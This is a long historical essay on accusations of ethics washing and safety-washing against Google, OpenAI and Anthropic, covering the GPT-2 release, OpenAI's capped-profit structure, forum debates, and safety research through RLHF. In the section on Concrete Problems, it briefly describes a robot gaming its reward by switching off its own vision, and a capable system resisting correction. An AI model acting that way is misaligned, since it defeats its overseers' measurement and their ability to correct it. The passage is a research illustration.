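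Google fired Mitchell in February 2021. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by moving confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of the company. According to press reports, she had been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and to speak up about Gebru's firing.

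Many critics concluded that a company will support ethics research only until it threatens an important product. Both sides' accounts fit that reading, but neither proves it. Both sides agree that Google stopped its employees from putting their names to the paper, but they disagree about whether the reason was its quality or its message. Employers often review what their staff publish, and complaints about rushed submissions are normal. But later that December, Reuters reported on internal documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult its policy and public relations teams before writing about certain topics. The Abdallas cite these documents as an especially egregious case of influence. The documents make it more likely that Gebru had run into a policy and not just an impatient manager.

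The episode does not fit well with the usual idea of ethics washing, in which the ethics work is empty. Gebru's team did serious work, and that work caused the conflict. The better charge against Google is that it took credit for employing independent-minded researchers but kept control over what they could publish. Critics could at least name a particular paper and say what Google had done about it, which they could not do in the case of Google's advisory council.

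### Ethics bashing

The legal scholar Elettra Bietti argued in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020) that criticism of ethics washing was also doing harm. She accepts that ethics washing exists and is increasing, but thinks people who condemn it have begun to treat ethics itself as the problem, which she calls "ethics bashing". In her view, they confuse moral philosophy with the boards and codes that companies have set up in its name. They also assume that philosophy competes with political organising, or that it is an academic exercise with no practical use.

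Metcalf and colleagues quote a possible example of ethics bashing. At a conference in 2018, the human rights lawyer Philip Alston said half-jokingly, "I want to strangle ethics". He objected that ethics is undefined and unaccountable compared with human rights. As an objection to company codes, this is close to Wagner's position and compatible with Bietti's. It becomes ethics bashing only if it means that moral reasoning is useless. Bietti persuasively answers that the critics need moral reasoning themselves. Someone who wants a ban on facial recognition has to explain why a ban is better than a test for bias, and that explanation will include a judgement about privacy, fairness or freedom. For Bietti, ethics is a way of evaluating such policies and doesn't commit anyone to self-regulation.

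Gijs van Maanen of Utrecht University replied in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics* (2022) that this defence excuses philosophers too easily. He agrees that companies' use of ethics is different from ethics as an activity, but argues that ethics was so easy to misuse because academics had been producing what companies needed, short lists of general principles. His example is a paper in which Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls analysed six sets of guidelines and combined them into a single framework. Van Maanen thinks that people who write such lists share some responsibility for what companies do with them, much as engineers do for the misuse of their products.

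Van Maanen recommends starting from particular cases. The philosophers Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin had served in the 1970s on an American commission on research with human subjects. Its members, who came from very different backgrounds, usually agreed about what to do in specific cases but began to disagree when they tried to explain their principles. Van Maanen draws on their experience and on the political philosopher Raymond Geuss to argue that ethicists should study a technology in its actual setting and compare it with similar cases. An ethicist studying one police force's facial recognition system would ask who had bought it, whom it misidentified and what happened to them, and a company would find the answers much harder to use as publicity than a principle such as "respect human dignity".

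A company could still misuse the method by choosing which cases ethicists study. An ethicist who depends on a company for access will study the products it is willing to show, so the problem of funding and control remains. Van Maanen mentions funding and lobbying as other possible explanations but sets them aside. Google's treatment of Gebru suggests that they matter at least as much as the style of philosophy, since her paper was about specific systems and their effects.

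In *Technology Ethics in Action*, Green (2021) moved the question from whether ethics is desirable to who gets to define it. His survey of the industry's ethics efforts includes OpenAI, which he describes as aiming to reduce the "existential threat" from AI. He lists it beside the Partnership on AI and does not ask whether worries about extinction raise different issues. Critics of ethics washing were therefore treating a safety lab as a small part of their subject by 2021, but Green's article does not show that anyone in the existential-risk community took the accusation from them.

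### Machinewashing

All these writers use "ethics washing" somewhat differently, which makes it hard to say what would count as evidence against the charge. Peter Seele and Mario Schultz, two scholars of business ethics, tried to fix this in 2022 with a model of "machinewashing". Researchers from the MIT Media Lab, Ochigame's former workplace, had used the word in the Boston Globe in 2019 for public relations campaigns that create an illusion of progress on AI. Seele and Schultz define it as an organisation's strategy of misleading people about the ethics of its AI through what it says, does or leaves out, including symbolic actions and covert lobbying against stricter rules.

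"From Greenwashing to Machinewashing" bases its model on research on greenwashing, including the work of Delmas and Burbano and of Lyon and Montgomery. The model has five parts: the conditions that encourage machinewashing, the organisation's goals, its practices, concrete examples and the outcomes. Take the invented company Larkfield. No law requires it to have its models reviewed, but the public is uneasy and a rival has an ethics board, so it has reasons to announce one too. Its goal is a better reputation with recruits and ministers. Its practice is to advertise the board and keep quiet about the letter it ignored. The outcomes might be easier hiring and, if the truth comes out, a loss of trust in every such board.

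Each part of the model suggests a testable prediction. For example, if weak regulation encourages machinewashing, the gap between companies' ethical claims and their conduct should be wider in countries without AI laws. Seele and Schultz offer the model as a starting point and list questions for others to investigate, but did not test this prediction themselves.

They also explain why testing companies' claims against their conduct will be harder than it is for greenwashing. Unlike a visible oil spill, a biased algorithm may harm people who never learn that it existed. Outsiders often cannot inspect the software, and an update can change it overnight. Fewer watchdogs monitor AI companies than polluters.

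Because Seele and Schultz define machinewashing as a deliberate strategy, a researcher also needs evidence of what the organisation intended. Their model suits a company that hides a critical letter, but it is much less useful for the problem the Abdallas describe, where honest researchers may together produce a misleading picture because of who funds them.

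## Doubts about OpenAI and Anthropic as safety organisations, 2018–2021

Academic critics of ethics washing largely ignored OpenAI before 2021. By then the lab had published promises that outsiders could check, withheld a model on safety grounds, created a for-profit company and lost several of its best-known safety researchers. The clearest accusation that it used safety for publicity came from machine-learning researchers who thought its fears were exaggerated. People who worried about existential risk mostly objected that OpenAI, though sincere, was making the danger worse.

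### The Charter

In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter, a page of principles to guide its work until AGI arrived. In it, OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and says its primary duty is to humanity.

OpenAI's most unusual promise is to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start helping it if that project comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years. This partly answers the objection Bostrom and Hoffman had raised, that a close race leaves nobody time for safety. But OpenAI decides which rivals are value-aligned, so the promise doesn't apply to a lab it distrusts, and Hoffman had expected labs to hurry because they distrusted each other.

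The Charter also says that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocacy for policy and safety would not be enough. The fact that the lab mostly does capabilities research therefore doesn't by itself show a gap between its claims and its conduct, since OpenAI had announced that it would do this and gave safety as the reason.

OpenAI also openly told Congress that much of its research was about pushing the frontiers of AI capabilities. Clark (2018), *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, made the statement to a House subcommittee on 18 April. Clark, the lab's strategy and communications director, attached the Charter and called for researchers, companies and policymakers to develop "ethical norms" together. He argued that norms had already led companies to fix biased systems "without the need for hard laws", and that acting early would avoid a need for "reactive regulation".

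Wagner objected to this kind of argument in his chapter later that year. Metzinger's definition of ethics washing, which includes organising ethical debates to avoid regulation, might cover it too. But Clark also said that agreed norms would make AI easier to regulate and could become templates for law, and he wanted the government to measure AI progress itself. His suggestion to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress until 1995, also makes it unlikely that he only wanted to keep the government away.

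In its Charter, OpenAI was much more cautious about openness than its founders had been in 2015. It still published most of its research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in future. Sutskever had told the other founders much the same thing privately in January 2016. The mission statements in OpenAI's tax filings changed in the same direction. In 2016 and 2017, OpenAI wrote that it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way" (Fortune, 2026). Willison, who tracked every edit, found that OpenAI dropped this aim in 2018.

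One LessWrong reader called the Charter "pretty encouraging" but did not know whether OpenAI could stick to it. Another doubted that the lab had ever promised unconditional openness, and quoted Andrej Karpathy, one of its researchers. Karpathy had said within weeks of the launch that OpenAI was not obliged to share everything and that its name was in that sense a misnomer. For people who had agreed with Alexander's essay, a less open OpenAI was an improvement.

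### GPT-2 and the charge of publicity

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. The model could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed ways people might abuse it, such as writing fake news, impersonating others or automating spam, and said the lab would therefore release only a much smaller version. It also quoted the Charter's sentence about publishing less.

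OpenAI called the partial release an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. It aimed to limit who could do so at first and to give the field time to discuss how to publish such work.

Many researchers did not believe this explanation. François Chollet, creator of the programming library Keras, was among those who called the announcement a publicity stunt and fearmongering, according to VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI’s controversial model is a potential threat to society*. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, summed up the mostly negative reaction of academics who worked on language, who held that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to generate hype.

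The first half of the complaint was partly right. GPT-2 was mainly a larger version of a model that the same team had published months earlier, with about ten times as many parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. But its results were unusual. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* pointed to LAMBADA, a test in which a program has to predict a word from a long passage. The test is scored by *perplexity*, which is roughly how uncertain the program is about the right word, so lower is better. GPT-2 scored 8.6, compared with a previous record of 99 and about 1 or 2 for people.

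The second half depends on whether holding the model back could have done any good. Howard, who had helped to develop some of the methods behind such models, estimated what it would cost to copy. OpenAI's previous model had taken eight graphics processors a month to train. If ten times the parameters needed ten times the computing, copying the new model in a month would take eighty processors, or ten rented servers at about $5,300 each. The total would be around $50,000, perhaps twice that with trial and error. Someone willing to wait ten months could buy the equipment for about $20,000.

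On these figures, secrecy would give the world a couple of months to prepare, much as computer security experts warn a software maker before publishing a flaw. But a foreign government wanting to interfere in an election could easily find $100,000, while a small organisation wanting to study or detect machine-written propaganda could not. Howard said he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model, because both choices looked bad. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, opposed OpenAI's policy in a live online discussion that included OpenAI researchers, which VentureBeat reported. She argued that it would hurt students and academics with the fewest resources and would barely slow down anyone malicious. The Gradient's *OpenAI* argued for release and compared the model to Photoshop, which is fairly harmless because everyone knows that photographs can be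 faked.

These are arguments that OpenAI chose badly. There was little evidence about its motives, which a critic would need to show that it was seeking publicity. OpenAI did benefit from the announcement, which attracted attention and ended by inviting readers who were excited about such models to apply for jobs. Critics also complained that journalists had seen the full model at work when researchers could not. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that OpenAI had published only a bullet-point list of risks, with nothing like a rigorous assessment. One might have expected a lab that was mainly worried about misuse to explain the danger in more detail.

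On the other side, Howard noted that the lead author on a long report about the malicious use of AI now worked at OpenAI and was heavily involved in the decision to withhold the model. OpenAI had also asked people outside the lab to comment on drafts. It may not have wanted the kind of coverage it got. The Next Web's *Who’s afraid of OpenAI’s big bad text generator* blamed the media for focusing entirely on the withheld model, which left researchers arguing about hyperbolic headlines instead of how to publish risky work.

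OpenAI's next steps fit its stated reasons better than the charge. In May it released a version with 345 million parameters, about a quarter of the full size, and shared the two larger versions with partners who were studying the risks. In August it released the next size up. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that researchers still disagreed about whether the original decision had been a smart precaution or a stunt. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* listed work others had done in the meantime, including a tool for detecting machine-written text and a paper on how to release such research. OpenAI released the full model in November. A lab that had only wanted headlines could have stopped after February, though the critics could reply that the model had never been dangerous. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown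 University, thought the announcement had certainly succeeded in prompting a discussion.

The GPT-2 complaint alleges misleading branding, which makes it closer to a safety-washing charge than most of what the existential-risk community was writing at the time. But OpenAI was accused of exaggerating how dangerous its product was, which is unusual for safety-washing. The complaint fits only the half of the definition in *Beware safety-washing* about misleading people into thinking that safety is a big priority for a company. Howard and VentureBeat report the accusation without mentioning ethics washing, a term that Google's advisory council would make famous only weeks later.

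### The capped-profit company

On 11 March 2019, less than a month after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI (2019) said that it would need to invest billions of dollars in the coming years, mostly in computing and staff, and that it had created a company, OpenAI LP, to raise the money. The company capped investors' returns, and its first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Any returns above the cap would go to the original non-profit, whose board controlled the company.

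OpenAI promised several protections. Investors and employees signed documents saying that the company's duty to the Charter came before their returns. Only a minority of board members could own a stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy was still on the board, and so was LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Hoffman's charitable foundation was an investor, which was the kind of situation the voting rule was meant to cover.

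The cap would take effect only if OpenAI became one of the most successful investments in history. Until then, investors had the same reasons to want fast growth as in any other company, so the protection depended mainly on the board. OpenAI also reserved the right to change the details of the structure, which became the subject of later disputes over the lab's pledges.

In March 2019 OpenAI wrote that it was focusing "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products", and that it hoped to work out how to earn money only after it had created safe AGI. In July Microsoft announced that it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI would use Microsoft's cloud computing and license some of its own technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for bringing that technology to market. By June 2020 OpenAI was offering paid access to GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor.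 Fortune's comparison shows that OpenAI's tax filing for 2019 still described its goal as unconstrained by a need to generate financial return. The non-profit that filed the form had some justification for saying this of itself, but most of OpenAI's staff now worked for a company with investors.

In February 2020, Karen Hao, who had accused Google of ethics washing two months earlier, published a report on OpenAI's culture in MIT Technology Review. She had spent three days at OpenAI's office and conducted nearly three dozen interviews, many with current and former employees who insisted on anonymity. She concluded that OpenAI's private conduct did not match its public claims, because competitiveness and the need for money had eroded its founding ideals of transparency, openness and collaboration.

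Hao's charge has the elements of a washing charge, and it rested on testimony from OpenAI employees, which critics of GPT-2 had lacked. However, readers could not check what the anonymous employees said. The ideals she thought OpenAI had betrayed were also mostly about openness, so a reader who agreed with Alexander or Bostrom could accept everything in the report about secrecy and think better of OpenAI for it. Hao is still the clearest link in these years between the ethics-washing charge and doubts about a safety-branded lab, but she covered both as a journalist and was not part of the existential-risk community.

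### The LessWrong debate of August 2020

GPT-3 also made people on LessWrong uneasy about how much OpenAI was investing in capabilities. In August 2020 a user asked, "Is OpenAI increasing the existential risks related to AI?" Another user thought asking about intentions made sense only if the questioner wanted to know whether the people at OpenAI were bad. The questioner did not want to accuse them of anything, and changed the question to whether OpenAI's work would *unintentionally* increase the risks. The new wording assumed good intentions, which left deliberate deceit out of the discussion.

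Vaniver, a user who had worked at MIRI and knew some people at OpenAI, began by asking what "increasing" meant, since it requires a baseline. He used MIRI as an example. One could compare the actual world with one where all of MIRI's employees vanish, where MIRI collapses and they find jobs elsewhere, where another organisation absorbs MIRI, or where MIRI has slightly more or less money. The answers could differ greatly. For instance, a researcher who would otherwise work at Google adds much less to the total danger by joining OpenAI than one who would otherwise have left the field. The questioner then chose a baseline in which OpenAI did not exist but its researchers did.

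Vaniver saw three main obstacles to an answer. The first was that people use public discussion both to find out what is true and to coordinate what they do. Someone who thinks OpenAI is dangerous may therefore pick the argument most likely to persuade people rather than the one most likely to settle the question. The people who know most are closest to the lab and have the most reason to be careful. Vaniver pointed out that it would be easy to name three OpenAI researchers who were reducing existential risk and very hard to name three who were increasing it.

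The second obstacle was that indirect effects are hard to predict. Suppose that OpenAI exists because DeepMind alarmed its founders, and that OpenAI eventually builds beneficial AI where DeepMind would have failed. DeepMind would then have reduced the risk by provoking a better competitor, even though its own work increased it. The same could be true of OpenAI, so it is hard to judge a lab before the outcome is known.

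Finally, OpenAI was doing many different things, so a single verdict would hide most of what mattered. Vaniver preferred narrower judgements, such as that giving everyone access to AI seemed to make things worse. OpenAI had apparently moved from the idea of sharing access to AI to that of sharing its benefits.

These obstacles also apply to washing charges, though not equally. A critic doesn't need to predict the future of AI to show that a lab broke a promise, so the second obstacle mostly affects charges about the overall effect of a lab's work. The first affects both kinds of charge, because the only people who know about a broken promise may be unable to talk about it. The third is a reason to be careful with phrases like "safety organisation", since a lab can have an excellent safety team and a reckless release policy.

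Vaniver's own opinions were tentative. He thought the "Open" in OpenAI's name no longer fitted, and that this was good. He guessed that the share of its technical staff working on risks was higher than DeepMind's and lower than MIRI's, but didn't know whether it was high enough. He thought a lab's main effect might be on the people it hired, including how lunch conversations with colleagues shaped their beliefs, and he suggested that people who took safety seriously should consider working there.

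Ben Pace, who worked on LessWrong, was more doubtful. He thought anyone trying to build AGI should meet exceedingly high standards. OpenAI seemed to him to be trying to build it as fast as possible and by a different route from DeepMind, which might shorten the time left for safety work. He also expected to disagree substantially with OpenAI's leaders about what made alignment hard, and said this alone made him pessimistic.

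But Pace was impressed by OpenAI's release practices and capped-profit structure. Both seemed to him like decisions against the lab's short-term interest for the sake of humanity, and they had changed his opinion of it considerably. He was also grateful for its support of safety researchers such as Christiano and Chris Olah, and said his overall view could easily change.

Chollet and Pace therefore drew opposite conclusions about OpenAI's sincerity from the same decision on GPT-2. They had largely the same evidence about the lab's motives but different beliefs about the danger, and each had some reason for his view. If the model was harmless, OpenAI gave up little by withholding it and gained publicity. If language models were going to become dangerous, it was accepting harm to its reputation among researchers in order to establish a habit that would matter later.

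Other users defended OpenAI's large models. One argued that existing methods were like unexploded uranium, and that OpenAI was refining it in tiny quantities. If making models bigger could produce something dangerous, it was better to find out gradually than to wait until someone could scale up all at once. The same user thought OpenAI made concern about safety respectable, because people listen to experts with an impressive demonstration. Another argued that a capped-profit company was less likely to misuse powerful AI than an ordinary one, although OpenAI was also speeding up capabilities for everyone. None of them accused OpenAI of misleading anyone or mentioned ethics washing.

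### The departures and Anthropic

Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's research, left in December 2020, and several colleagues left around the same time. Christiano left in January 2021 to start his own alignment organisation. In May 2021 Amodei and a group of former colleagues announced Anthropic, which called itself an AI safety and research company. It had raised $124 million in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, the early DeepMind investor who had spoken about DeepMind's ethics board. Amodei's sister Daniela became Anthropic's president.

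Anthropic's founders had also helped make the public case for OpenAI as a safety-minded lab. One of them, Clark, had brought the Charter to Congress, and he and both Amodeis were among the seven people who wrote the GPT-2 announcement. Open Philanthropy had relied on Dario Amodei's advice when it chose to fund OpenAI. Karnofsky, who had since married Daniela Amodei, left OpenAI's board in 2021.

Outsiders could only guess why the group had left. In October 2021 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum treated the departures as a warning sign and asked why readers were not "freaking out". A former OpenAI employee who had moved to DeepMind in 2019 replied that people with inside experience and a negative impression felt constrained in what they could say publicly and also had conflicts of interest. The writer then found five addresses for others who had left and wrote to them all. This was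 an example of Vaniver's first obstacle. Without testimony, the departures could have followed a quarrel about safety, commercial plans or who should be in charge.

The departures from OpenAI to Anthropic were also less complete than many people thought. One reader had heard that Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, had joined OpenAI that year and was running an alignment team. *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, a later LessWrong post, listed five mistaken beliefs, including that most people working on alignment at OpenAI had left for Anthropic. A commenter replied that this correction was technically true but quite misleading. The share who left depends largely on who is counted, since Amodei had influence over safety at OpenAI without belonging to its alignment team.

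Anthropic got a gentler reception than OpenAI had. People who saw the departures as a protest tended to hold them against OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders had the reputation for caution that OpenAI seemed to be losing. Yet Hoffman's objections to OpenAI applied almost unchanged to Anthropic, another well-funded lab that planned to work with large models and presented itself as a safety organisation. Its best defence was Dewey's argument that safety research needs capable systems. At its launch, Anthropic had done hardly anything that could be compared with its claims, so doubts about it could only concern what it would do.

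### Yudkowsky and the debate of October 2021

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and had warned about superintelligence for two decades, was much harsher than anyone in the 2020 debate. In a 2021 Twitter thread about Musk, he wrote that the OpenAI launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival". He said a "nascent spirit of cooperation" had existed before the launch, and he blamed Musk for turning a shared danger into an argument about who would get the technology. In his view, nothing else that those involved had done with their lives mattered in comparison.

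Yudkowsky objected to the founders' public statements because they encouraged people to want AI of their own, not because they were insincere. Sincerity would have mattered little to him, because a company that honestly tries to build a safe AGI is still dangerous if nobody knows how to align one. In a September 2021 conversation, according to a MIRI transcript published that November, someone suggested that the trouble was mainly a failure of coordination. He replied that relative to any remotely plausible level of coordination, "we have a technical problem".

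In October a LessWrong user who was unsure what to make of the tweets posted *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*. The user asked what had happened to the spirit of cooperation, whether someone should talk to Musk and, before either of those, whether people should discuss such questions publicly at all.

Lincoln Quirk opposed criticising OpenAI in public. He argued that forum users did not understand its plans or incentives, so their advice would be useless to it, and that public criticism could start a culture war. Employees might feel that friends were plotting against them. Those with doubts might leave, and those who stayed would listen less. He preferred private conversations, and thought OpenAI was sincerely trying to make the world better. Anna Salamon disagreed. She said she had once acted as if a "benevolent conspiracy" of well-informed people were handling these matters in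 private, but now believed in it less. She thought people needed a public place to reason because they had no private one where they shared a memory across organisations.

An employee who had worked at OpenAI for more than five years sided with Salamon. They said that the possibility of increasing existential risk had caused them deep discomfort and anxiety "countless times", and that newer colleagues suffered from it too. The comment is weak evidence about what OpenAI's leaders believed, but it suggests that safety was more than a slogan to the staff.

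The commenter who made the most detailed case against OpenAI in the discussion listed three effects. First, OpenAI had spread the belief that researchers should share their work with everyone, which would put pressure on labs to publish when caution mattered most. Second, it had increased the number of leading AGI labs from one to two. Third, it had published papers showing that language models keep improving as they get larger, which drew in competitors and investors. The commenter admitted that all this would presumably have happened eventually, but said OpenAI had sped it up.

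Others questioned whether faster progress was worse. One suggested that if large language models lead to AGI, the world was better off learning this from OpenAI than from DeepMind, which had far more resources and could have gone from the discovery to AGI in less time. Another compared publication to the inspections in nuclear arms treaties, arguing that a lab can risk stopping to think about alignment if it knows its rivals are at most a few months ahead, but has to assume the worst if it knows nothing about them. The critic of OpenAI replied that leading labs could share information with one another without publishing it, and mentioned Anthropic in passing as a lab that OpenAI might trust.

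Only a few remarks concerned branding. A supporter of open-source AI complained that OpenAI no longer released anything to the public except marketing, which is a charge of false openness. Another user, defending the lab on a forum full of critics, called it the only organisation they knew of that was explicitly dedicated to AI safety and also advancing the technology. Hoffman had worried in 2017 that people would come to see OpenAI this way and assume that the safety problem was in good hands. The comment is one example of that impression and can't show how common it was.

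The Effective Altruism Forum writer came closest to criticising OpenAI's safety branding, asking whether anyone had a strong reason to think that the lab "remains dedicated to safety". The writer quoted Altman as saying that OpenAI aimed more to make something good happen than to prevent something bad. Altman had said this openly, so the remark is weak evidence of deception, but it was awkward for anyone who recommended OpenAI to donors or job seekers as a safety organisation. The writer listed possible responses, including ending donations to OpenAI and no longer endorsing its non-safety jobs on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice group linked to effective altruism.

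The writer also listed organising Microsoft's employees against funding OpenAI, citing as a precedent the Google employees whose protests against military contracts had led to Google's AI Principles. The existential-risk community was evidently watching the campaigns against large technology companies and was willing to copy their tactics. Neither the writer nor the people who replied took up the campaigners' charge of ethics washing.

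## When research itself came under suspicion, 2016–2022

Most of the doubts about OpenAI and Anthropic concerned the labs' purpose and trustworthiness, but some people doubted research papers and methods themselves. A sincere researcher who is independent of any company can describe an experiment accurately and still contribute nothing to aligning a system more capable than its makers. The research version of the safety-washing charge depends on this possibility, and the argument about it began with an influential paper from 2016.

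### Five problems for a cleaning robot

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described five research problems concerning accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour from poorly designed machine-learning systems. Three of the six authors worked at Google Brain, and the others at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Their running example is a robot that cleans an office, and each problem is a way for it to go wrong:

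- *Negative side effects.* The robot knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean.
- *Reward hacking.* Its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- *Scalable oversight.* It should throw out sweet wrappers but keep a stray phone, and nobody has time to answer a question about every object.
- *Safe exploration.* It experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
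- *Distributional shift.* It learned its habits in an office, and they are dangerous on a factory floor.

The paper turns these stories into technical puzzles. To prevent side effects, a designer might penalise the robot for changing its surroundings. The simplest penalty is *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀), the distance between the room's current state, *s*ᵢ, and its starting state, *s*₀. But a robot with this penalty would resist every change to the room, including changes that people make. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would look if the robot had stood still. That works badly when the robot is carrying a heavy box, because suddenly doing nothing could cause harm.

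A machine-learning researcher could start work on such a puzzle without any opinion about superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues wanted this, writing that one "need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents productively, and that doing so could make the discussion speculative and imprecise. They chose problems that were ready for experiments, suggested some experiments, and reviewed earlier work on subjects such as robustness. People who already studied those subjects could see that their work belonged to AI safety. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls the paper a landmark, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still used its list of problems eight years after it was published.

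### The complaint about dilution

Making the subject more approachable also made the word "safety" less precise. Amodei and colleagues noted that public discussions often used "AI safety" to mean reducing the risk of accidents. In that sense, a robot that avoids breaking the vase is a success for AI safety. But *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* says that the field focuses on long-term risks from artificial general intelligence, and then lists the same five problems. Someone who accepts both descriptions could easily conclude that research on keeping robots from breaking vases reduces the risk of extinction, which may be true but needs an argument.

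Sarah Constantin and Ben Hoffman had made this complaint in 2017, when they feared that researchers would mistake what the two of them saw as the easy part of alignment for the whole problem. There is some evidence that the harder part did go largely undiscussed. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. One reason they suggested was that most of the relevant work also applies to smaller problems, which researchers use to explain it more concretely. They cited *Concrete Problems* as an example, but called the overlap "a feature, not a bug" because it could lead to collaboration with people who worked on present-day safety and ethics.

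The complaint is weak against *Concrete Problems* itself, because the paper openly set superintelligence aside. It is stronger against anyone who later used the paper's list to make routine robustness work sound like progress on existential risk.

The paper's approach also has a good defence, because some mistakes look the same in weak and powerful systems. A cleaning robot that resists every change to an office is a nuisance, but a very capable system with the same flaw might prevent people from correcting it. Studying a simple case on paper or in a toy experiment can also reveal that a promising idea is wrong before it is used in a real system. Amodei and colleagues considered penalising a robot for having too much influence over its environment, using a standard measure from information theory. They noticed that an agent with a button that cuts the power to a million homes would score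 only one bit, because it can either press the button or not.

The defence works only if the lesson carries over to more powerful systems. Critch and Krueger warned that a technique that works on current systems but fails on stronger ones could create "a false sense of security". They thought it was important to research which techniques would carry over.

### "Existential safety" and claims that outsiders can check

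Critch and Krueger used a more precise term, "existential safety", for the prevention of human extinction. They considered the AI systems of 2020 too limited to pose an existential risk. A self-driving car could kill someone, so its safety was a real problem, but a solution would count towards existential safety only if it also worked for much more powerful AI. They viewed AI ethics similarly, since unfairness or a lack of accountability might not injure anyone in 2020 but could threaten humanity's survival if AI came to affect the whole world.

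Critch and Krueger then described 29 research directions, each with a section on possible harmful side effects. They included directions with such effects because leaving them out would have produced "a very empty document". To support discussing side effects, they quoted a group of computer scientists who complained that their colleagues saw their own work through "rose-colored glasses" and proposed that peer reviewers should require authors to also discuss the harms. The group was criticising computing in general, so Critch and Krueger were drawing on a wider debate about research ethics.

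The new term, "existential safety", makes it harder to present a result about cars as one about extinction. But it doesn't show whether a particular method helps, and a careless or dishonest author could use it as easily as "safety".

Two months earlier, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) had noted in its executive summary that ethics principles are not binding and that outsiders often can't tell whether a developer follows them. When principles and conduct diverge, it said, outsiders can't hold the developer to account, "fueling accusations of 'ethics washing'". It cites a 2020 news report by Elizabeth Gibney in Nature about the fight over ethics at the largest machine-learning conference. Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI, and his dozens of co-authors included Krueger, OpenAI's Jack Clark, and people from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk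 in Cambridge and Bostrom's institute in Oxford.

This is direct evidence that the term had reached people who worked on existential risk two years before the first known written definition of "safety-washing". It is stronger evidence than Olle Häggström's endorsement of Metzinger, which came from one person on his own blog. Brundage and colleagues also cite Mittelstadt's paper on principles and the survey by Jobin and her co-authors, so they knew some of the academic literature. But they treat ethics washing as a charge others make against AI developers, and as a reason for developers to offer better evidence. They do not say in the summary that OpenAI was guilty of it, nor do they extend the charge to alignment research. According to a note on the title page, most contributors did not necessarily endorse everything in the report. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions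 of Ethical AI*, found twelve mentions of ethics in this report, more than in any other OpenAI publication they studied. They suggest that working with outside partners gave OpenAI more reason to discuss ethics explicitly.

As a remedy, Brundage and colleagues proposed that developers make "verifiable claims", statements that could turn out to be false and whose likelihood can be judged from evidence. They compared this to flying, where passengers trust an aircraft because of the laws, institutions and technology behind it, and a publicity campaign about safety would not be enough. For AI, they recommended measures such as outside audits, rewards for people who find flaws, and shared records of accidents. For example, an auditor who knew how much computing power a company owned might notice that its reported projects could not have used all of it.

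Larkfield, the invented company that ignored its own review board, would have had more trouble doing so if it had promised that the board would see every model thirty days before release and publish its opinion. It is easy to check whether a company keeps that promise, but almost impossible to check a statement like "We take safety seriously."

Research is harder to check this way. Brundage and colleagues concede that narrow properties are easier to verify than the general ones people usually care about, such as safety. A research team can prove that its chatbot does better on one test, but it would have more trouble proving that the method would work on a more capable system.

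### How training on human feedback works

Researchers argued most about *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. People can't judge everything a system does, which is the oversight problem from *Concrete Problems*. RLHF addresses this by using their judgements to train a second program, which predicts what people would approve of and supervises the system. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), the early paper by OpenAI and DeepMind, estimated that 5,000 human judgements took about five hours and would cost roughly $36 at the American minimum wage.

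OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, called the resulting models InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for the project, which had three steps:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This used about 13,000 prompts, some from customers and some from the contractors.
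2. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked several answers from a model. OpenAI used the rankings to train a *reward model*, which predicts which answer a contractor would prefer.
3. The language model from the first step answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored its answers, and a training algorithm adjusted the language model to earn higher scores. The contractors did not have to judge these answers.

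GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word on web pages, which is different from doing what someone asks. Suppose a customer types "Write a letter to my landlord about the broken boiler." On the web, that sentence might belong to a list of writing exercises, so the model could reasonably continue with another exercise, even though it may be able to write the letter. Human feedback trains it to write the letter, which makes it both more obedient and more useful to the customer.

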